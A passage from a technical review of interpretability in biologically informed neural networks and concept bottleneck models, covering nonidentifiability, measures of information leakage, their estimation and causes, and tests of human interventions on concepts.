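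*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, which appeared in May 2026, tests whether the named units represent the things they are named after. One network, the teacher, has known weights and stands in for the true biology, producing outcomes for a set of inputs. A second network, the student, has exactly the same connections and learns from the teacher's inputs and outcomes without noise, which are much better conditions than any biologist could expect.

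The student could reproduce the teacher's outcomes perfectly without recovering the weights between genes and pathways or the activity of the pathways. This happened whether the task was to predict a category, a number or a survival time, and with different biological structures and depths. The study attributes the failure to nonidentifiability, not just to too many parameters or poor training.

### Identifiability

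Internal structure is identifiable if the training data and the objective determine it uniquely, up to harmless relabelling. An invented network with three genes shows how this can fail. Pathway P contains genes 1 and 2, and pathway Q contains genes 2 and 3. The outcome y is the sum of the two pathways:

P = g₁ + a·g₂, Q = b·g₂ + g₃, y = P + Q = g₁ + (a + b)·g₂ + g₃.

Suppose that in truth gene 2 acts only through pathway P, with a = 2 and b = 0. The outcome depends only on the sum a + b, so any two weights that add up to 2 give the right outcome for every possible patient. For a patient whose gene values are all 1, three of the possible networks would display these activities:

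| a | b | Activity of P | Activity of Q | Outcome y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A doctor who read the first network would blame pathway P, and one who read the last would blame Q. Collecting data from more patients would not help, because the networks give the same output for every patient. Real networks also apply curved functions to the sums, which rules out some of the alternatives, but enough remained in the teacher-student study that recovery failed.

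Retraining with different seeds can reveal this problem, but agreement between seeds doesn't rule it out. Many training procedures add a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the example, a² + b² is 4 for the true weights and 2 for a = b = 1, so a small penalty would lead every seed to the middle row of the table and produce the same wrong display each time. The sparsity penalty in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network can have the same effect, because it pushes training towards the smallest set of curves, whether or not that set matches the process behind the data.

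This failure is different from leakage. In the example, pathway P depends only on its own genes and carries no information about anything else, and no unlabelled path reaches the outcome. Purity and exclusivity can both hold while accuracy fails, because P's value is not the true activity of the pathway. The network is easy to read, but it shows only one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

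Training on outcomes alone never checks the intermediate values, so measures against leakage, such as rounding those values, wouldn't solve the problem. Concept bottleneck models largely avoid it because their concept loss compares each unit with an annotation.

### How closely pathway units can match the truth

Outcomes can still provide a good deal of information about the structure. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) simulated how quickly a plant's buds grow. In the simulation, 1,600 genes affect growth through four substances, and the network had a separate group of units for each substance. Kontolati and colleagues specified which genes affect which substance, then trained the network on noisy growth times from 1,994 plants without giving it the amounts of the substances.

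The network's value for sucrose had a correlation of 0.93 with the true amount. The correlations for two hormones, auxin and cytokinin, were 0.88 and 0.87. The correlation for a third hormone, strigolactone, was only 0.15. In the simulation, changes in strigolactone have little effect on growth, so the growth times provide little information about it.

The signs of these correlations flipped at random from seed to seed, while their sizes stayed stable. A high value could therefore mean a lot of sucrose in one network and very little in another. Kontolati and colleagues accept that the outcomes don't determine the sign or scale of the values, and don't treat the values as biological measurements. They argue that the connections at least bring the right information to the right unit. This is compatible with the teacher-student result, because a value can correlate strongly with the truth even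 if the weights that produce it are wrong.

The units that affect the outcome most aren't always safe to trust. Trusting them would have worked in the simulation, where strigolactone had the least influence. But when Kontolati and colleagues trained networks on real maize to predict flowering time, the value for *zap1*, the gene with the second-largest influence, correlated only weakly with the gene's measured activity.

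The connections may also be wrong. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added 100 random false connections to networks that model signals inside cells. If the penalty on large weights was strong enough, training shrank the false connections more than those taken from a database. They call passing this test necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model. Passing shows that training can suppress some false connections, but not that the weights on the remaining ones are right.

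Accurate predictions are also not strong evidence that a network's named parts represent the pathways they are named after. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) propose comparing every pathway network with a copy that has randomised connections, to test whether the biology contributes to its accuracy. Their results led them to suspect that pathway databases are too noisy or that current methods use them poorly. According to *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), there is also no standard way to turn a database into layers, for example when one pathway contains another, so two teams could build networks with different named parts from the same database.

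The most direct remedy is to measure some of the intermediate values and use them in training. When Kontolati and colleagues added a loss that rewarded correlation with the true amounts of the four substances, all four matched well, including strigolactone. Growth predictions also improved when there were few training plants. They were almost as good when only half of the plants had these measurements, but the improvement disappeared when only 10% did. On the maize data, the extra loss didn't improve accuracy, and forcing the units to match measurements more strictly made predictions worse.

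## Measurements of leaked information in trained concept models

The units of a concept bottleneck model have annotations, so researchers can compare how much a trained unit reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this kind on knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with only one of the ten clinical findings in the bottleneck and measured the root mean square error in the predicted arthritis grade. A head that received the finding's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained models, whose single unit was supposed to represent the same finding, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The joint model's error with all ten findings was 0.42, so a single unit did nearly as well as ten, regardless of which finding it was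 supposed to represent.

Independently trained models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, about the same as with the true concepts. Training did not reward their encoders for learning about the grade.

Comparing errors shows that a model leaks information, but it doesn't show which units are responsible or whether those units also carry information about each other.

### Scores for the two kinds of leakage

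Parisini and colleagues turn concepts-task and interconcept leakage into scores. The concepts-task score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y), the entropy of the answer, is the uncertainty about it in bits before anyone looks at the concept. The interconcept score for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Averaging over all concepts and over all pairs gives two figures for the whole model. The second term in each formula allows for legitimate relationships. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, the two units can carry information about each other without penalty.

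In the earlier example, species A has red wings and a long beak, but only "red wing" is on the concept list. The true concept carries 0.31 bits about the species, while the leaky unit with its four values carries all 0.81, so CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. If the list also contains "long beak", with a unit that outputs exactly 0 or 1, the interconcept score can be calculated too. The wing unit's four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits and reveal the beak completely, so the first term of the score is 1/√(2 × 1) = 0.71. Wings and beaks are independent, so nothing is subtracted and ICL is 0.71.

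The concepts-task score compares amounts of information, so it can miss leaked information when a unit has lost an equal amount of the information it should carry. For example, a "red wing" unit that responded only to the beak would score 0 if it carried 0.31 bits about the species, because the true wing concept carries exactly as much. Low concept accuracy would show that the unit was wrong, so the score should be reported with concept accuracy.

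Leaked information is harder to detect when it appears only in the combination of two units. Suppose half of all photographs have a bright sky and half show the right species. The decimals of one unit depend on whether the sky is bright, and those of another on whether the sky's brightness matches the answer. Both scores would be 0 because neither unit alone carries information about the answer or the other unit, even though the two together determine the answer.

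*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a measure that covers both cases:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

This measure is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once someone knows all the true concepts, minus the uncertainty that remains once they also know the predicted concepts. It is 0.5 bits for the unit that responds only to the beak.

### Estimating the scores

With a finite set of photographs, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information between two units with a method based on nearest neighbours. The method plots each photograph as a point in a plane, using the two units' values as coordinates, and measures the distance from each point to its third-nearest neighbour. It then counts how many photographs lie within that distance of the point on the first unit's value alone, and how many on the second's alone.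 If the units are unrelated, many photographs are close on one value but far apart on the other, so the counts are large, whereas small counts indicate high mutual information. The method does not require dividing the values into bins beforehand.

The method works best for single numbers. With vectors, its error depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a true yes-or-no concept from an estimate for a 16-number vector gives a meaningless result. The interconcept score also divides by entropies, so for continuous values it can depend on the scale of the numbers as well as on leakage. Doubling every logit, for example, adds 1 bit to the usual continuous entropy but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

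The conditional measure compares two classifiers. One learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, the other from the true and predicted concepts together, and the estimate is the difference between their average losses. The researchers tested it on generated data with 30 levels of leakage and up to 10,000 examples. In nearly every set-up, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell, but their size and steadiness depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees that correct each other's errors, was the most reliable.

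Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. Each estimate is the difference between two classifiers' losses, and each loss, on average, overstates the uncertainty it is supposed to measure. If the classifier with more inputs learns less well, the estimate can fall below zero. The same kind of error can produce a small positive estimate for a model that doesn't leak, and the error can't be detected from that estimate alone.

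### Differences that accuracy misses

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models with almost identical accuracy but different amounts of leakage. On computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, two soft models differed only in λ, the weight on the concept loss. In both models, the concept units' outputs rounded to the correct labels, and every answer was correct. When the researchers gave the models' heads the true concepts in place of the predicted ones, the model with λ = 0.1 still got every answer right, but the model with λ = 0.01 scored 67 percentage points lower than a head trained on true concepts.

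The two leakage scores distinguished the models in this pair and in two others, but an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did not. To compute the older score, researchers train a small network for every ordered pair of concepts to predict one concept from the other's unit, then compare the results with predictions from the other concept's true value. These networks turn out differently each time, so the score is noisy. It also ignores concepts-task leakage, and it was well above zero for hard models whose CTL and ICL scores did not differ significantly from zero.

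Across many models trained with different encodings and values of λ, the new scores also correlated with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones:

| Dataset | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score | Oracle Impurity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured solids, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

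On the medical images, the concepts-task score only weakly predicts what will happen when a doctor corrects a model, since a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. But this score was the only one of the three whose correlation was significant on all eight datasets.

### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to test four suspected causes.

**Weak concept supervision.** Raising λ reduced leakage at first, but the scores then levelled off above zero. This fits the theoretical result that some leaky code lowers the total loss at any finite λ. With λ at 10 or more, models on a small tabular task reached 90% accuracy in only three of five training runs, and leakage in soft models of the coloured solids rose again. A designer can therefore tune λ to a useful range, but may find no setting within it that eliminates leakage.

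**Over-expressive concepts.** The annotations were yes-or-no values, so a continuous unit could carry more information than the annotation it represented. Logit models leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and their lowest achievable leakage was higher on every dataset. The two encodings leaked similar amounts at low λ, but raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models.

**Incomplete concept sets.** The researchers removed 90 of the 112 bird attributes and 8 of the 18 skin lesion concepts. Heads trained on the remaining true concepts were right about 84% of the time on both tasks, down from nearly 100%. Soft models leaked more with the shortened lists in 14 of 15 comparisons across five datasets. When λ was low, they leaked enough to be about as accurate as models with the full lists.

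**A misspecified head.** A linear head can't compute every function of the concepts, so the encoder may compensate by passing extra information about the task through its concept predictions. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons that paired a linear head with a non-linear task. One of the three tasks is a doubtful example because a linear head can compute it. Its formula, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2, is true when c₃ is present together with c₁ or c₂, which is equivalent to c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3. The head trained on true concepts reached only 69% on this task, which suggests a problem with its training. The two image tasks are better evidence, with linear heads reaching 81% and 86% on the true concepts.

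An incomplete concept list and an inadequate head both lower accuracy on the true concepts, so low accuracy alone doesn't show which is the cause. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building the full model, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible head recovers the lost accuracy, the linear head was the problem. If no head does, the list is probably missing information the task needs, and stronger concept supervision generally won't prevent the model from leaking it.

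### Leakage in concept embeddings

Parisini and colleagues measured leaked information in concept embedding models, both in the probabilities that users see and in the vectors that the head receives. Estimates for the vectors aren't comparable with estimates for true concepts, so the team compared them only with estimates for vectors from other models.

The models whose vectors carried more information about the answer were more accurate, but concept accuracy had no such relationship with task accuracy. Earlier experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues are consistent with this. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the accuracy of their embedding models essentially unchanged, though it should have fallen if the models needed those concepts to identify birds.

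As λ and the rate of simulated interventions during training rose, the leakage scores of the probabilities fell, as in a standard bottleneck, but the vectors unexpectedly carried more information about concepts other than their own. A user who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that stronger supervision was making the model leak less. Some of the increase in the vectors may be harmless where concepts are correlated, because a vector that tracks its own concept more closely also reveals more about related ones. The vector measure cannot correct for this because it has no true-concept baseline to subtract.

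The simulated interventions can also cause what Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. During training, the simulated user always selects the correct vector, "present" or "absent", so the network can lower its loss by putting more information about the answer into that vector than into the other one. When a birdwatcher later sets "red wing" to "present", the prediction improves partly because the chosen vector contains more information about the species. This leakage appeared in models trained on the bird and tabular datasets, but not in those trained on the other three.

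### Where concept predictors look

If a unit detects leg colour, its value should depend on the pixels that show the leg. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the unit. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the unit would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, such as random noise, changes it gradually into the photograph, and adds up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph.

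In Margeloiu and colleagues' examples, the map for "wing pattern" covers the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlights the leg for "leg colour", although the model predicted the colour correctly. The maps were just as diffuse for independently trained models as for jointly trained ones, so the species loss can't be the only cause.

The annotations are a likely cause. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same concept labels, so the encoder can predict leg colour from anything that identifies the species. A unit trained this way can be accurate on familiar species but fail on a bird with unusually coloured legs.

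Saliency maps alone can't establish whether a unit has learned only its intended concept. A good wing detector might need the whole bird to locate the wing, which would make its map diffuse. A unit that encoded feather texture along with wing colour could still have a neat map, because it would depend entirely on pixels inside the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks. Covering the leg in the photograph and checking whether the unit's value changes would be a more direct test.

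They also used saliency to compare how heavily different heads relied on each concept when classifying birds. The pattern for a head trained on true concepts accounted for 47% of the variance in the sequential model's pattern, but only 24% in the joint model's. Someone who used the joint model's head to learn which attributes distinguish the species would reach rather different conclusions than they would from the head trained on true concepts.

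### A near-zero score can hide a bypassed bottleneck

Concept values free of leaked information are little help if the model doesn't use them. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both leakage scores for four architectures on their robot-sorting task. They trained each architecture once, with a concept list that covered only six of the ten types of foot. They also applied the rounding test, in which they rounded each model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 and gave them back to the model as if a person had entered them.

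| Model | Concepts-task score | Interconcept score | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

(The last column averages over different numbers of entries and covers only the robots on which the researchers intervened.)

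The energy-based model's scores show almost no leakage. It encodes the image once and uses that encoding both to detect the concepts and to predict the type of robot directly. It predicts the type from the concepts only when someone intervenes. Until then, the displayed concepts don't affect the prediction, which is why their values carry almost no extra information.

On three concept lists from automated pipelines, switching the energy-based model from the bypass to its own predicted concepts lowered its accuracy by 40 to 45 percentage points. A user could not have predicted this drop from the leakage scores alone.

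The standard model's result is misleading in the other direction. Its leakage scores were clearly above zero, but rounding its concept values did not hurt its performance, so its head was not relying on the decimals. The scores measure what the concept values contain. A separate test is needed to determine whether the answer depends on that content, or on the concepts at all.

### The cost of removing non-concept information

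Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage with properties they had deliberately left off the concept list. For each hidden property N, they trained one classifier to predict it from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's representation Z. They report the reduction in uncertainty as a share of the total:

[H(N|C) − H(N|C,Z)] / H(N).

At 0%, the representation adds nothing to what the true concepts reveal about the hidden property. At 100%, the concepts reveal nothing about the property, and the representation reveals it completely.

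This measure also works for an ordinary network, which allows a direct comparison. Each table cell gives the percentage of uncertainty removed, then the percentage accuracy on the task. The first two datasets contain controlled images with known properties, and the other three contain photographs.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Autoregressive hard concepts | Minimal model, strongest penalty |
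|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D objects | 35.0 / 100 | 28.1 / 99.9 | 43.2 / 100 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D solids | 45.5 / 100 | 18.1 / 100 | 15.8 / 100 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.4 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 3.9 / 75.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.5 / 91.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 90.7 | 1.6 / 89.9 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

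On the three sets of photographs, the standard bottleneck carried nearly as much information about the hidden properties as the ordinary network did. The figures for birds and animals were low even for ordinary networks, possibly because the listed attributes already predict most of the hidden ones. On the controlled images, the standard bottleneck removed some of the information, especially for the solids.

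The two kinds of network can hold similar amounts of information but arrange it differently. Almudévar and colleagues found that the bottleneck models' representations generally matched the concept labels more closely overall, in that images with similar concepts had similar representations. However, the standard bottleneck was not consistently better than the ordinary network on a test of whether each unit captured at most one concept. Training on concepts seems to organise the layer around them without reliably separating them into different units.

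The models also carried some information about the orientation of the solids, which was irrelevant to the answer and absent from the concept list. The standard bottleneck reduced uncertainty about orientation by 21% and the embedding model by 41%, close to the ordinary network's 43%.

#### Hard and autoregressive concepts

In the table, the autoregressive model of Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez has as much hidden information in its representation as the standard bottleneck does. The model rounds the concepts after computing that representation, so the head can't receive the hidden information. Accuracy fell steeply on the controlled images, where the concepts have little to do with the answer, and by one to five points on the photographs.

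These drops measure how much the standard models had relied on leakage. On the MPI3D objects, the standard model reached 99.9% accuracy, but its concepts support only about 24%.

The autoregressive design is less accurate than a standard soft model in some experiments on realistic tasks, but not in others. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), it identified 76% of birds correctly, compared with 71% for a jointly trained soft model and about 65% for hard models without the autoregressive step. Learning how concepts go together may recover much of the accuracy lost to rounding. An ordinary network reached 92% under the same conditions.

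#### Minimal concept models

Almudévar and colleagues designed the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model to reduce leakage. It adds a penalty on I(Z;X|C), the quantity that is zero for a pure unit. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. The noise makes a difference as small as that between 3.00 and 3.01 useless for carrying extra information, and larger differences incur a larger penalty.

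For the controlled images, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about the hidden properties. Concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds and stayed at 100% on the controlled images. Task accuracy fell by two to four points on the photographs and much further on the controlled images, to about the level that hard concepts allow. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered hidden information only from 18.5% to 17.6% and reduced accuracy by three points.

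On the solids, the weakest penalty reduced information about the hidden properties from 18.1% to 2.5%, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Hard concepts support only about 30% accuracy on this task, so the representation must still have contained the answer, which was the shape of the solid. The measure missed this because the hidden properties in this test were the colours of the floor and walls. With the next stronger penalty, accuracy fell to 32%.

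Researchers can compute this measure only in experiments, because elsewhere the hidden properties have no annotations. Almudévar and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute and found that the Oracle Impurity Score ranked models in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. This seems to conflict with the finding of Parisini and colleagues that the score is too noisy to separate models. However, Almudévar and colleagues compared whole architectures with large differences in leakage, which a noisy score can still rank.

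#### A penalty that appears to cost nothing

Galliamov and colleagues also penalise information, and report better accuracy in most cases. Their training objective favours high values of

I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ),

where Z is here an earlier representation that feeds the concepts. The last term discourages the predicted concepts from carrying information about the input, and β sets its strength. They applied two versions of the penalty to six kinds of concept model. These are results for bird photographs with the first version:

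| Model | Impurity score before | Impurity score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.7 | 2.0 | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Hard, joint | 4.3 | 2.6 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Hard, independent | 3.8 | 3.6 | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| Autoregressive | 3.9 | 2.8 | 76.1% | 77.7% |
| Probabilistic | 4.3 | 2.4 | 71.8% | 74.1% |
| Embeddings trained for interventions | 8.7 | 6.2 | 75.9% | 77.8% |

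On a more varied set of everyday objects, the soft joint model improved from 80% to 85%. On animals, the differences were small and went in both directions.

Lower leakage probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy. The hard independent model gained 4.5 points while its impurity score barely moved. The penalty also required small changes to the models, which may have helped training in other ways.

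The table's evidence for lower leakage relies on the Oracle Impurity Score, which does not detect concepts-task leakage and gives hard models nearly the same score as soft ones. The study's second measure, the Niche Impurity Score, measures information spread over several units, but Parisini and colleagues found that it tended to be higher in models that leaked less. The training objective also rewards high I(Ĉ;Y), which counts as leakage once it exceeds what the true concepts reveal about the answer.

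Galliamov and colleagues also tracked the information in their models during training. In some cases, the penalised model's concepts carried more information about the input than the standard model's, although the penalty should reduce this information. They suggest that standard models compress too much and lose useful features. If so, the penalised models predict better because their concepts carry more information about the answer. Without the concepts-task score, it is unclear how much of this extra information belongs to the concepts.

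An incomplete concept list affected the impurity score more than the penalty did. Removing the most predictive half of the bird concepts raised the soft joint model's score from 4.7 to 16.3, and the penalty then lowered it only to 13.3.

#### Confining leakage to part of a decision tree

A designer may accept some leakage if users can see where it happens. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a decision tree as the head and trains it first on true, hard concepts. The tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no tests on the concepts. The method then tries to split each leaf further using the predicted probabilities of the concepts tested on the path to it. All the examples in a leaf share the same true values for those concepts, so any useful split must come from extra information in the probabilities.

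The reduction in uncertainty from the split measures the leakage. Suppose a leaf contains 20 sixes and 20 eights, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty. A split at a probability of 0.7 for "thick" produces one group with 18 sixes and 2 eights, and another with 2 sixes and 18 eights. Each group has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the leakage in this leaf is 0.53 bits. Each new group must meet the original tree's minimum leaf size. Otherwise, the method could find a split simply because it was allowed to make smaller groups.

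If the concept probabilities can't split a leaf further, it stays free of leakage and users can read its rule as before. For the other leaves, users see the hard rule followed by the soft one, and can choose to stop at the hard rule. In the reported results, the extra splits improve accuracy, as one would expect when the concept list is incomplete. The method can also analyse a jointly trained model after training, although that model's probabilities may not reflect real confidence in the concepts. A user can then see that the model separates two digits at a probability of 0.7 for "thick", but still has to work out which property of the image that threshold reflects.

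## Intervention tests: whether changing a concept has the expected effect

An intervention test measures how the model responds when someone changes a concept unit, whereas leakage scores measure what the unit contains. Researchers replace predicted concepts with the true ones, usually one after another, and record whether the model's answers improve. If an expert could give a better answer from the corrected concepts, the model should be able to as well.

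### The original test

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who knows the true value of every concept. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical findings reduced the error in the predicted arthritis grade (on a scale from 0 to 3) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained models were slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but they were the most accurate once the expert had corrected all ten, because their heads had learned from true findings.

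Corrections didn't help every model. In a jointly trained model with a concept weight of 0.01, a hundredth of the weight in the main x-ray model, entering the true findings slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the head was linear than when it was a three-layer network, although both versions were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. They concluded that a model's accuracy on concepts and answers isn't enough to predict how much corrections will help.

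For bird photographs, the simulated expert corrected related attributes together, for instance by stating the wing colour once instead of answering separate questions about red, black and brown wings. Accuracy rose substantially after several such corrections. But after the majority vote on labels, each species has its own fixed combination of the 112 attributes. An expert who enters all of them has in effect identified the species, so even a model with poor concept units can score well if its head recognises the combinations.

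The result also depends on which concepts people correct and how reliable their corrections are. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a well-informed choice of concepts could reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual strategy, for the same number of corrections. Tests that use the true labels show the best case, because real corrections can be wrong. In the robot-sorting task of Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting at most one concept per robot raised a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2% when the corrections were always right, but only to 89.8% with an expert's corrections and 84.7% with a language model's.

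### Entering a correction into a logit

To correct a concept represented by a logit, Koh and colleagues replaced the logit with the 95th percentile of that unit's values on the training photographs if the concept was present, or the 5th percentile if it was absent. They called this ad hoc and suspected that it made corrections less effective. Corrections did work better when they trained a joint model whose head received probabilities instead, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

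Almudévar and colleagues object that this procedure has no basis in probability theory. Someone who enters "red wing" should give the head a value that the unit typically takes for red-winged birds. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of those values is

p(z|c) = p(c|z) p(z) / p(c),

so it depends on p(z), how often the unit takes each value overall. Inverting the sigmoid ignores p(z). Percentiles over all the birds don't solve the problem, because they don't separate birds that have the concept from birds that lack it. Suppose only 4% of birds have a crest and the "crest" unit correctly gives them all higher values than the rest. The 95th percentile then belongs to a bird without a crest, so a user who enters "crest present" gives the head a value that means "no crest".

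The procedure can also overwrite leaked information. In the earlier example, species A has red wings and a long beak, and the "red wing" unit encodes both properties, with a logit of −6.9, −4.6, 4.6 or 6.9, all equally common. The 95th percentile is 6.9, the value for a red-winged bird with a long beak. If a user confirms that a short-beaked bird has red wings, the procedure raises the logit from 4.6 to 6.9, and the model's answer to whether the bird is species A changes from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes". Entering the true wing colour for every bird lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, even though every wing prediction was already right.

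### Corrections that make answers worse

Critics of leakage expect this kind of failure whenever a correction overwrites leaked information, and Almudévar and colleagues found some support for this. In their standard bottleneck models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. Models that round their concepts mostly avoided this, and minimal models with a weak or medium penalty on extra information responded best. On animal photographs, where all the models carried little hidden information, they responded about equally well. These results fit the criticism, but the standard models used the percentile procedure, which could itself have caused some of the added error. The x-ray model that got worse is less ambiguous evidence against weak concept supervision, because Koh and colleagues entered the true numbers directly.

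Corrections can fail for reasons other than leakage. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that two other concept models, one of them a post-hoc bottleneck, became less accurate on birds as the researchers entered true concept values, and attributes this to the models not having learned the concepts faithfully. A mismatch of scale is another possible cause, since a post-hoc model's scores are lengths along a direction and needn't lie between 0 and 1.

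Skirzyński and colleagues saw two further kinds of failure. The accuracy of their energy-based model fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after at most one perfect correction per robot, probably because any correction makes the model predict from its concepts instead of directly from the input. In another test, a probabilistic bottleneck classified every robot as the same type, and corrections rarely changed this. The model replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and the two vectors had ended up nearly identical.

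### The case for benign leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga replied that leakage can interfere with corrections but doesn't always. The experiments used a shortened list of 22 bird concepts, covering seven of the original 28 groups. Concept embedding models, probabilistic bottlenecks and hybrid models with a few unlabelled units all leak, yet they responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained soft model, or better. Joint logit models, hybrids with 500 unlabelled units, and embedding models trained without simulated interventions also leak, and corrections hardly improved them. With the full list of 112 concepts, corrections did improve these three designs, though less than they improved the independent model.

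The harmless cases are the benign leakage defined earlier, which must meet two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the residuals hold whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts. The second, localisation, has an exact form:

I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ).

Here C̄ᵢ is the component of concept i that people overwrite, Rᵢ is its residual, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The component adds as much information about the answer, given everything else in the model, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

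Localisation fails, for example, if the residuals contain an exact copy of the wing colour. The "red wing" component then adds no information, so the head's output need not depend on it.

The loss that Espinosa Zarlenga adds to encourage benign leakage, with every listed concept set to its true value, is

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because it is the simpler solution. The encoder could store a second copy of the wing colour in the residuals, and the head could learn to use that copy, but a component already holds the wing colour. Training with L_int also favours that component more directly, because the value entered there is always right, whereas a copy predicted from the photograph is sometimes wrong.

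After training with a heavily weighted L_int, all three unresponsive designs improved with corrections, and so did an opaque network. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons near the opaque network's output, assigned one concept to each, and overwrote them with true concept values while computing L_int. The network still learned to respond to corrections, even though it had no concept loss and information could bypass the chosen neurons. Those neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 81%.

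### Does the bird experiment show that leaky models are interpretable?

Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether a leaky model is less interpretable than one with little leakage. The leaky model was a hybrid with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled units, trained with L_int. The comparison model was an independently trained soft bottleneck. Both had linear heads, so it was possible to list each model's five units with the largest weights for each species and count how many the two lists shared.

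| | Hybrid with L_int | Independent soft model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species, without corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC on concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top-five units shared with an independent model | 4.3 | 4.5 (a copy with another random seed) |

The hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 of its top five units with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the independent model interpretable shouldn't also call the hybrid trained with L_int interpretable.

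The unlabelled units improve accuracy, but the accuracy figures don't show what those units contain. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a linear head given the true values of 22 bird concepts reached 84.9%, while a hard bottleneck that had to predict them reached 47.9%. Most of the independent model's errors therefore seem to come from mispredicted concepts, not missing ones. The hybrid's 73.3% is still below 84.9%, so its unlabelled units could partly be providing extra evidence about the listed concepts. They must also contain some information that the 22 concepts lack, because after several concepts were corrected, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 corrected.

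Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that nobody can cleanly change one concept if an unlabelled path also carries information about it.

The concept AUC measures the accuracy of the labelled units, not their purity, and doesn't cover the 500 unlabelled units at all.

Comparing the largest weights is more relevant, but many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose a species' score gives each of the 22 concept units a weight of 1 and each of the 500 unlabelled units a weight of 0.3, and all the units vary independently by the same amount. The five largest weights all belong to concept units, but the unlabelled units account for 67% of the variance in the score. The unlabelled units also have no fixed range, so one with large values can have a large effect even if its weight is small.

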